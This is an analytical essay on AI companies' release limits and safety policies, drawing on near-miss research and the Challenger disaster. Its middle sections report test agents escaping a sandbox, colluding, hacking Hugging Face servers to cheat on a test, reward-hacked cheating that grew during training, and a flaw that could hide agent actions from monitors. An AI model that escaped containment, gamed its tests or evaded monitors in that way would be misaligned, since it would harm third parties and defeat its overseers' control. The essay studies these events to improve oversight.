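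| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board approves changes to the policy | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not name |
| If a rival has weaker safeguards | Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain its reasoning if the rival's risk is an important part of it | OpenAI may lower its requirements under set conditions | The rival's model counts as a reason to think that a release adds little risk |

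Anthropic considers its models able to automate AI research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. It has also made commitments for cases where it can be confident that other developers are taking equivalent precautions. Outside these cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

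OpenAI's exception lets it weaken its safeguards only if a rival has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that weakening its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

The difference matters most when nobody is sure how close a rival is. In that case OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, but Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply, because the promise requires clear evidence of a lead. An executive who habitually overestimates her rivals would therefore find it easier to go ahead under Anthropic's rule. But OpenAI's rule could hold back a careful company for months while its staff gather proof of something they already know.

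Google DeepMind sets fewer conditions on how it may take rivals into account. It can accept lower security for a model if comparable models have weak security too, and it argues that some protections do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that company's framework, finds the governance section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

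### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's policy used to specify the safeguards that each dangerous capability required, and it committed the company to pausing if those safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. The company replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic said it would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better.

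Anthropic had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape the law. It said this had only partly happened, citing the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. It also argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

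In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In a second post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers must trust the company to do what it thinks is right. He also cited the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks that if Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends to the industry, at least while it is ahead, voluntary self-government has largely failed.

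In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant objected that if the pledge had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so from the start. This is a strong objection to any claim that the policy merely became clearer, but it doesn't show that the new policy is worse. As calculated earlier, a company that is almost sure its rivals will go ahead may do no good by waiting. However, that argument supports an exception for a race that has begun, and Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise before it had seen such a race.

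The new policy also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, say when it considers those risks high in absolute terms, and share the full report with at least 200 employees. These requirements help outsiders judge its decisions but don't oblige it to stop.

### OpenAI's limit and the Astra models

Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI's strictest limit. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls, without waiting for proof that the model was that dangerous. It had already paused some training after the Hugging Face incident in July.

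OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read strictly, this meant stopping all development until that standard existed. OpenAI stopped part of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls. This is a reasonable interpretation if those controls amounted to the standard for the work they covered, but the framework provides no way to check, because OpenAI had put off writing the standard. It had expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI still described the update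 as future work.

The company therefore had to decide what would lift the halt while it was preparing to launch the model. It did have evidence of better safeguards. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI added monitors that could stop a suspicious task, and initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

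The April 2025 framework gave no pass mark for such tests, so someone satisfied with 90% refusals and someone who insisted on 99% could both claim to be applying it. OpenAI's limit did make the company slow down, at considerable expense, but the terms for starting again depended on judgments made under the pressure that advance limits are meant to avoid.

### The claim that nine companies moved their limits

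The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* states that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew. The claim appears in a picture caption, which doesn't cite a study, name the nine companies or explain what counts as moving a threshold.

*Common Elements* also lists twelve companies, so it may be the source of the "12", but it compares what their policies have in common and is not evidence for the "nine". Until someone lists the companies and the changes, the figure is best treated as unsupported. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment is well documented, but one case is weak evidence about the other eleven companies.

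Even a reliable count would not show why the companies made the changes. Moving a threshold can make a policy stricter, by lowering the level at which a capability triggers safeguards, or looser, by raising it. Some edits do neither, such as Anthropic's clarification in April 2026 that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI's abilities, not in researchers' productivity.

### Learning from evidence or giving way to pressure

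A company may loosen a limit because of new evidence or because of pressure, and timing offers one clue to which. Suppose a company releases a model every 13 weeks. If new evidence arrives at random, about 15% of the changes it prompts will fall in the two weeks before a release. Suppose 80% of changes made under pressure fall in those weeks. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, a limit loosened in those weeks has an 84% chance of being due to pressure. But companies do much of their testing just before a release, so real evidence may also arrive then. If half of evidence-based changes fall in those two weeks, the chance of pressure is only 62%.

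On 14 May 2025, according to its log of policy changes, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the rule to fit what it could deliver. But a company is also most likely to discover unworkable requirements in a standard when it first applies it.

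The February 2026 rewrite is just as hard to interpret. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. That is a good reason to replace a limit that depends on a clear test result. But Anthropic also removed its promise to pause when the promise was becoming more likely to apply. Either the unclear test results or the growing chance of having to pause could explain the rewrite, as could both together.

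The direction of changes is another clue. If limits start out about right and new evidence is equally likely to raise or lower them, the chance that at least nine of ten changes loosen them is about 1%. A company that had loosened its limits that often would need to explain why. It might have started with a wide safety margin, expecting to relax its limits as it learned more. That explanation would be more convincing if the company had given it at the start.

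Companies sometimes apply limits at inconvenient times. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of its safety framework just before its shares began trading in November. This is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always prevail, but how strong it is depends on what the activation required the company to do.

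Better records would make such cases easier to judge. Before testing a model, a company could write down which results would lead it to tighten or loosen a limit. If it then loosened the limit, outsiders could compare its reasons with what it had written. The company could also publish whether the new model would have stayed within the old limit.

Anthropic already keeps a similar record for its safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways round its safeguards at least as well as the participants in its public reward programme. It published the measure of success and a target date of January 2027, and said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original text and reports that the company met the goal in October. Anyone can compare the result with the original goal, though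 missing it would not have prevented a release.

A company could also apply a stricter limit at once but delay a looser one until after its next release. This would remove most of the temptation to rewrite a rule for a particular model. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish changes but allows them to take effect the same day. If the old limit is too strict, a delay could hold back a harmless model, which in the worked example would cost society $2 billion over three months. A company might therefore allow an exception if people with no stake in the launch agreed that the evidence was clear.

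### Legal limits on release

A company can't change a legal limit the way it can change its own policy. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a system that works much like licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

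When a government has access to a model before release, someone without a financial interest in the launch has a chance to object. But officials also have biases and incentives, and can block a useful model as well as a dangerous one. If they don't publish the standard they apply, outsiders can't tell whether a model they blocked was dangerous.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, which include requirements to assess and reduce severe risks. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale or order its withdrawal, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

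A fine can correct an incentive that would remain even if the company's judgment improved. In the worked example, the company gains $1.96 billion more by releasing immediately than by waiting. If its turnover is $100 billion, the maximum fine is $3 billion. That makes waiting the better choice if the company thinks it has at least a 65% chance of having to pay. If the chance is lower, the fine won't deter the company, and the power to keep the model off the market matters more.

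Legal limits also depend on what companies have to submit. Anthropic handles legal requirements in documents separate from its main safety policy. Mowshowitz worries that developers could satisfy the law with one document while basing their real decisions on another.

### Amodei's proposals and the speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

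Amodei rejects a complete pause as impractical and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out he was wrong. A promise to stop after a change of mind is much weaker than a release limit, because sunk costs and motivated reasoning can prevent the change of mind. Mowshowitz supports independent audits and evaluators but doubts they will have much effect unless someone can act on their findings. He also says companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

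The speed limit is the most specific proposal. Once a company finishes a frontier model, it would have to wait before using that model to help build the next one. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen later.

How much a wait slows development depends on how fast development already is. If each generation of models takes 180 days to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8% and a 90-day wait lengthens it by 50%. If AI cut the building time to 14 days, the 14-day wait would double the cycle and the 90-day wait would make it more than seven times as long. Even if building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would limit development to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four. Anthropic's version therefore guards against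 a sudden runaway but does little to slow development at its present pace. The effect of a wait also depends on what counts as a new model and on how much researchers can achieve with the previous one in the meantime.

The gap between 14 days and 60 need not reflect a bias. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and Anthropic now has shareholders to answer to. A law that applied to every American developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, though foreign companies could still gain ground.

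Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models as well, and that Amodei called the setbacks costly. The company says it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it published its criteria for satisfactory progress now, outsiders could check in January whether it had kept to them.

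## Learning from incidents that stopped short of disaster

A release limit depends on an estimate of the danger, and a company will revise that estimate as it watches what its models do. Most of what it sees will be reassuring. If each release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 50 releases without one is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. If the danger is 1 in 100, the chance is still about 60%. At 95% confidence, 50 releases without a disaster rule out only a danger above about 6% per release. Ruling out a danger above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such releases.

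### Reading the odds and learning them

Prospect theory's finding that people overweight small chances comes from experiments in which participants read the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared this with learning from experience. In the study, 100 students in Haifa made a series of choices between two options for small sums of real money. Half the students read a description of each option. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one for a final draw that counted.

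One problem offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, and only 36% of the students who read the odds took it, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if learning from experience makes people give rare events less weight.

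Many of the people pressing buttons had hardly seen the rare event. They typically made only 15 draws per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. This happens with small samples even when people reason perfectly. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a loss, they should see two losses each on average, but about 392 of them will see one or none.

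Later experiments found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was certain and much smaller when both were risky. When people could sample as much as they liked, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. Some gap remained even when their samples closely matched the true odds, so people may also give less weight to the rare events they do see. Psychologists dispute this, and *The reversed description-experience gap* (Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues) found the opposite pattern after controlling for biased samples.

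Unlike either group of students, an AI executive has both a written estimate of the danger and a record of past releases. The record may influence her more. When people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the sure loss at first, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they switch to the gamble. An executive could likewise be too cautious about her company's first release and too relaxed about its tenth, even if the written estimate never changed.

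### How people read a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did little harm. It should teach people more than an uneventful day does, because it shows part of how a disaster could happen. But Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in 2008 that people often take it as good news. In one experiment, people including NASA staff judged a fictional manager who had skipped an investigation of a possible flaw in a spacecraft. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that the flaw caused trouble but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the craft. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and higher than after the failure, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three versions.

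In another experiment, people controlled a rover on Mars and decided whether to drive through a forecast dust storm that might wreck it. Everyone received the same odds of damage, but those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. If the stated odds were right, the rover had survived those storms by luck, and its record was not evidence about the next one. But a participant who doubted the odds could reasonably have treated the record as some evidence that driving was safer, so part of the effect may not have been an error.

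What people learn from a near miss depends on how they see it. In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published experiments on near misses involving hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar pattern in the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents with no clear sign of serious danger. The airline records are better evidence than the experiments of how organisations behave, and they show that near misses do not always make organisations complacent.

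### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas burned through. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had first found gas damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any such damage. But the shuttle had returned safely, and as more flights came back with damaged rings, Thiokol and NASA began to treat some erosion as acceptable.

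The launch was forecast to be far colder than any before it. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch, in which the rings had been severely damaged. NASA officials objected that a ring had also been damaged on a flight at 75°F, so the link with cold looked weak. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

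Both sides had considered only the flights with damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident examined all 24 earlier flights together.

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used the full record to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. Their estimate was 13% or more at the launch temperature of 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The 13% figure is uncertain because 31°F is far below any temperature in the data, but the undamaged flights were enough to show that cold was dangerous.

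Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to fail. Working engineers said around 1 in 100, and managers said around 1 in 100,000. The 24 successful flights should have moved an undecided person only slightly towards the managers' estimate, because a run like that had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and a nearly 100% chance if the managers were. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, or about 1 in 68 flights. Feynman also objected to calling it a safety margin when a ring had eroded only a third of the way through. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody fully understood the joint.

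The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her 1996 book on the launch, called this process the normalisation of deviance. A team finds a departure from the design, studies it, decides the risk is acceptable and carries on. The departure then becomes the standard against which the team judges the next one. Vaughan concluded that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the joint was safe, so she rejected the popular story that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

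Vaughan's critics think she lets the managers off too lightly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in writing six months before the launch that a failed joint could kill a crew, so the damage had not become normal to everyone. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued that she blames culture when she should blame power, since the managers could overrule the engineers and did. Her account explains the years of acceptance better than the final evening, when the engineers objected and were overruled. The idea is also much easier to apply after an accident than before one, because every complex project tolerates some departures from its design and most of them never hurt anyone.

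### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave them weaker safeguards than its released models have and ran them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. AI agents working on separate tasks got out, cooperated without permission and attacked other companies' systems, chiefly those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and broke into OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

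These two accounts show how often the company could have acted earlier.

| Date | Warning sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent leaving messages for others, and agents going online without permission | The people who led the response in July did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
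| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team repaired the faults it had found, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | A second alert pointed to unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |

The response on 5 July most resembles NASA's treatment of the O-rings. The team treated the outage as an equipment fault and did not ask what it revealed about the models. But normalisation requires people to know about a departure and accept it, and here the people in charge did not understand what colleagues had seen in May. That was mainly a failure to pass on information. The decision of 27 June looks worse, though hindsight exaggerates how bad it was. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts its staff had rightly ignored, so outsiders cannot judge how careless they were.

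When OpenAI re-examined one of the training runs behind the model most responsible, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more frequent as training went on. A simple count of these behaviours might have exposed the problem. Some of the cheating had earned the model rewards, which may have encouraged more of it.

### What OpenAI changed

Besides the pauses in training, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and restored this work piece by piece under stricter isolation. It used to monitor only the work it considered riskiest, but now monitors all reinforcement learning, and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they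 can't. This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff let a test run because they saw no need to stop it.

The changes did not prevent another escape. On 2 September, the day before OpenAI released Astra, a different research model briefly gained limited access to the internet. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models and restarted training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days, so it would have begun more than two weeks after the escape.

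During that pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments instead of relying on accidents to find its weaknesses. The agents found several ways out, which the company then closed. Deliberate attacks like these can reveal in weeks flaws that a company might otherwise discover only through years of near misses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further flaws in a separate review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

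### Whether small damage means small danger

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the July incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He thinks people should ask what a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for limits could have done. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also argues that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to them, rather than treat it as one company's failure, because Anthropic and others have had similar, less severe incidents.

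This treats the incident as a disaster that almost happened, the reading that Tinsley and her colleagues found made people more careful. The reading is persuasive about the models' behaviour, which the amount of damage does not measure. His forecast of the harm is much less certain, because it assumes that abilities will grow quickly while safeguards and other companies' defences stay about as they are. In a Business Standard column, a Harvard economist calls the incident a stark warning but grants that the test was unrepresentative, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards. OpenAI's own later tests suggest that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the attack, but companies will go on removing those safeguards to find out what their models can do.

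Some critics see a pattern of false alarms. The Indian Express reports that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company held back its largest GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It released the model about nine months later, after reporting "no strong evidence of misuse" from the versions already available. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win rules that favour it. The GPT-2 episode counts only slightly against the people who raised the alarm, because a few months without a serious incident, like a few releases without one, are weak evidence about rare dangers. It also involved a far less capable system that could not have attacked anybody's servers by itself.

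### Whether a warning slows the race

In Tan's model of a race, the size of the catastrophe cancels out, so Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, will not slow the competitors. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals will even speed up. Tan makes an exception for an event severe enough to bring in new liability or an agreement to share the prize.

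But a warning can also make a developer less confident that its own system is safe, and this effect does not cancel out. In the earlier example of two countries, if an incident lowers the chance that either system is safe from 90% to 50%, the advantage of going first falls from $8 trillion to $4 trillion. That weakens the pressure to race, but the pressure would disappear only if the chance fell below 10%.

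OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access that Anthropic had offered. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed deliberate pacing. An unnamed source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic did not publicly treat its rival's accident as a reason to hurry, whereas a developer in Tan's model would if it thought itself safer.

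Other evidence fits Tan's prediction. OpenAI released Astra about six weeks after disclosing its part in the attack, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run so far. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". The incident therefore delayed the race by some weeks and led to better safeguards, but it did not end the race.

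OpenAI's slowdown is an imperfect test of Tan's model. The company slowed down partly because it suspected that Astra had reached its Critical level, and nobody can separate the effect of that suspicion from the effect of the attack. OpenAI also faced consequences its rivals did not, including a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and in Tan's model such private costs can restrain a developer. Tan's claim is about a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything, but a company does not lose everything by delaying one model for a few weeks.

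### Scoring an incident by what could have happened

Reporting rules based on actual harm would not cover most near misses. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill whose sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face when they introduced it in July. The bill would require developers to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if they happened outside structured testing. The attack happened during a structured test, so the bill would apparently not have required OpenAI to report it.

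Since 1979, American nuclear regulators have calculated how likely reactor incidents were to lead to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. They call an event a "precursor" if the chance was at least 1 in a million, and a "significant precursor" if it was at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. No radiation had escaped, but the regulators put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

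An AI company could do the same. Reviewers with no stake in the next launch would list everything that kept an incident from becoming worse, and separate the safeguards that worked as intended from luck. In the Hugging Face case, the agents acted only to get the answers to a test, and OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's own staff and AI agents with stopping the intrusion there. Neither was a safeguard OpenAI had built into the test. The reviewers would then estimate the chance that the same event would have led to disaster without the luck, both for the model involved and for the next, more capable one.

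Suppose an incident costs $5 million to clean up, and reviewers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that it could have become the $5 trillion disaster in the worked example. Its score is $500 million, a hundred times the actual damage. AI companies lack the records of failed parts that nuclear engineers use, so reviewers may disagree widely. But even if one estimates 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, their scores of $5 billion and $50 million both justify far more work than the cleanup cost alone would.

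Near misses should also change a company's estimate of the danger of its next release. Suppose a company thinks its releases are equally likely to carry a 0.1% or a 1% chance of disaster each, and that in either case nine near misses happen for every disaster. Its starting estimate is the average, 0.55%. After 50 releases without a disaster, a company that counts only disasters lowers its estimate to 0.45%, however many near misses it has had. If it also counts near misses, its estimate will vary widely depending on how many there were.

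| Near misses in 50 releases | Estimated danger of the next release | Best choice in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | Wait three months, then release |
| 1 | 0.18% | Wait three months, then release |
| 2 | 0.56% | Wait three months, then release |
| 3 | 0.93% | Do not release |

Counting near misses corrects excessive caution as well as recklessness. If the company has had none, it has good evidence that its releases are of the safer kind, and its estimate of the danger falls to about a quarter of what it would be if it had counted only disasters. The calculation assumes that the company changes nothing after each near miss. If it finds and fixes the cause, later releases should be less dangerous than the table suggests.

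Interpreting a count of incidents also requires knowing how many trials there were, and the engineers lacked that total because they left out the undamaged shuttle flights. According to Axios' August report on the Astra delay, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models during hacking tests. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. These counts are weak evidence about which model is safer unless one knows how many tests each model went through and how hard they were.

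The number of near misses a company records can rise because people look harder for them. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. If a company punished staff or halted a project whenever the count rose, people would soon stop looking. American aviation has addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots and controllers report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to penalise them. An AI company could also define a near miss in advance and check a random sample of its test runs every month, so that changes in the count would reflect the models' behaviour more than the effort spent searching.

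## Telling a biased decision from a deliberate gamble

An incident can show that a company underestimated a danger, but not whether it made an honest mistake, followed its incentives or knowingly gambled. To find out, a board member or regulator has to look at how the decision-maker made the choice.

### Five checks

| Question for the decision-maker | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| Does the choice follow from your own stated probability and loss? | If not, you weighed the danger wrongly or have another goal |
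| Who bears the loss? | If others do, an incentive may explain the choice without any bias |
| Would you choose the same if we described the gains as losses? | If not, the wording is influencing you |
| Would you choose the same if your rival vanished? | If not, the choice depends on your estimate of the rival |
| Did you write down your reasons before you knew the outcome? | If not, you may have found the reasons afterwards |

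Suppose the executive in the worked example wants what is best for society but releases the system at once. By her own figures, she should have waited, so her choice is a mistake. But comparing her choice with her figures can't show that the figures are wrong. If she had talked herself into halving her estimate of the danger, releasing at once would have been consistent with that estimate.

If a company makes more money by releasing early, profit can explain the release without any bias. A choice that costs the decision-maker money is better evidence of a sincere belief, although the belief may still be mistaken.

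To test the effect of wording, a judge could tell half the board in a memo that waiting still secures $8 billion, and the other half that it throws away $2 billion. With ten members, the result would mean little. Even if wording made no difference and each member had a 60% chance of voting to release, the "throws away" group would cast at least two more votes for release than the other group about 17% of the time. The judge would need a larger group, and would have to run the test before the members had taken a public position.

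If the executive says she would wait if she had no rival, her choice depends on her belief that the rival will go ahead. Someone judging the decision can ask what evidence she has for that belief and look at how she responded when the rival offered to slow down.

Written reasons matter because people judge decisions by their results. In a 1988 study by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people read about a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. They rated the decision more highly if they read that the patient had survived. A dated memo of an executive's reasons helps reviewers recognize that a failed gamble was sensible or that a successful one was careless.

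### How people come to believe their own side

A decision biased by motivated reasoning can pass several of these checks, because the bias changes the probability estimate before anyone writes it down. The best evidence for motivated reasoning comes from experiments that randomly assign people a side, so their earlier opinions can't explain what they end up believing.

In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before they bargained, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for coming close. When students knew their side before reading the papers, the motorcyclists guessed about $18,600 more than the drivers on average. When they learned their side only after reading, the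 gap was about $6,900. Pairs who knew their sides from the start failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the others.

Much of the bias therefore seems to enter while people read the evidence. An executive who has already promised a spring launch may read a safety report the way those students read the court papers.

Experience doesn't remove the effect. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied skilled debaters at international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. The debaters came to believe factual claims that helped their side and grew more confident in its case. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Neither experiment involved stakes such as a career or a large shareholding, so they can't show how strongly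 such interests affect the head of an AI company.

### Why optimists found and stay in AI companies

A company can also end up with optimistic staff even if nobody's opinion changes. People who start businesses tend to be confident already. In a 1988 survey of nearly 3,000 new owners by Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg, 81% gave their own business at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, but only 39% gave those odds to a business like theirs.

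Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. Of 100 qualified researchers, 25 put it at 2%, 50 at 10% and 25 at 18%, so their errors cancel out. If 80% of the most optimistic group, half of the middle group and 20% of the most worried group join AI companies, the staff's estimates will average 7.6%, and those of the researchers outside will average 12.4%. If the five most worried employees then resign in protest, the staff average falls to 6.4%.

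Resigning therefore has a drawback for anyone who wants a company to be more careful. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms to describe the choice as one between "exit", which lets people speak freely, and "voice", which keeps their influence inside the company.

Some people who stay aren't optimistic about AI. Hubinger, for example, estimates the chance of human extinction at over 10%. Such people may instead be optimistic about their employer. Amodei writes that the idea behind Anthropic was that its existence could lower the total risk from AI. He also writes that many recruits came because of its responsible practices. Someone who thought Anthropic was making the race worse would be less likely to apply.

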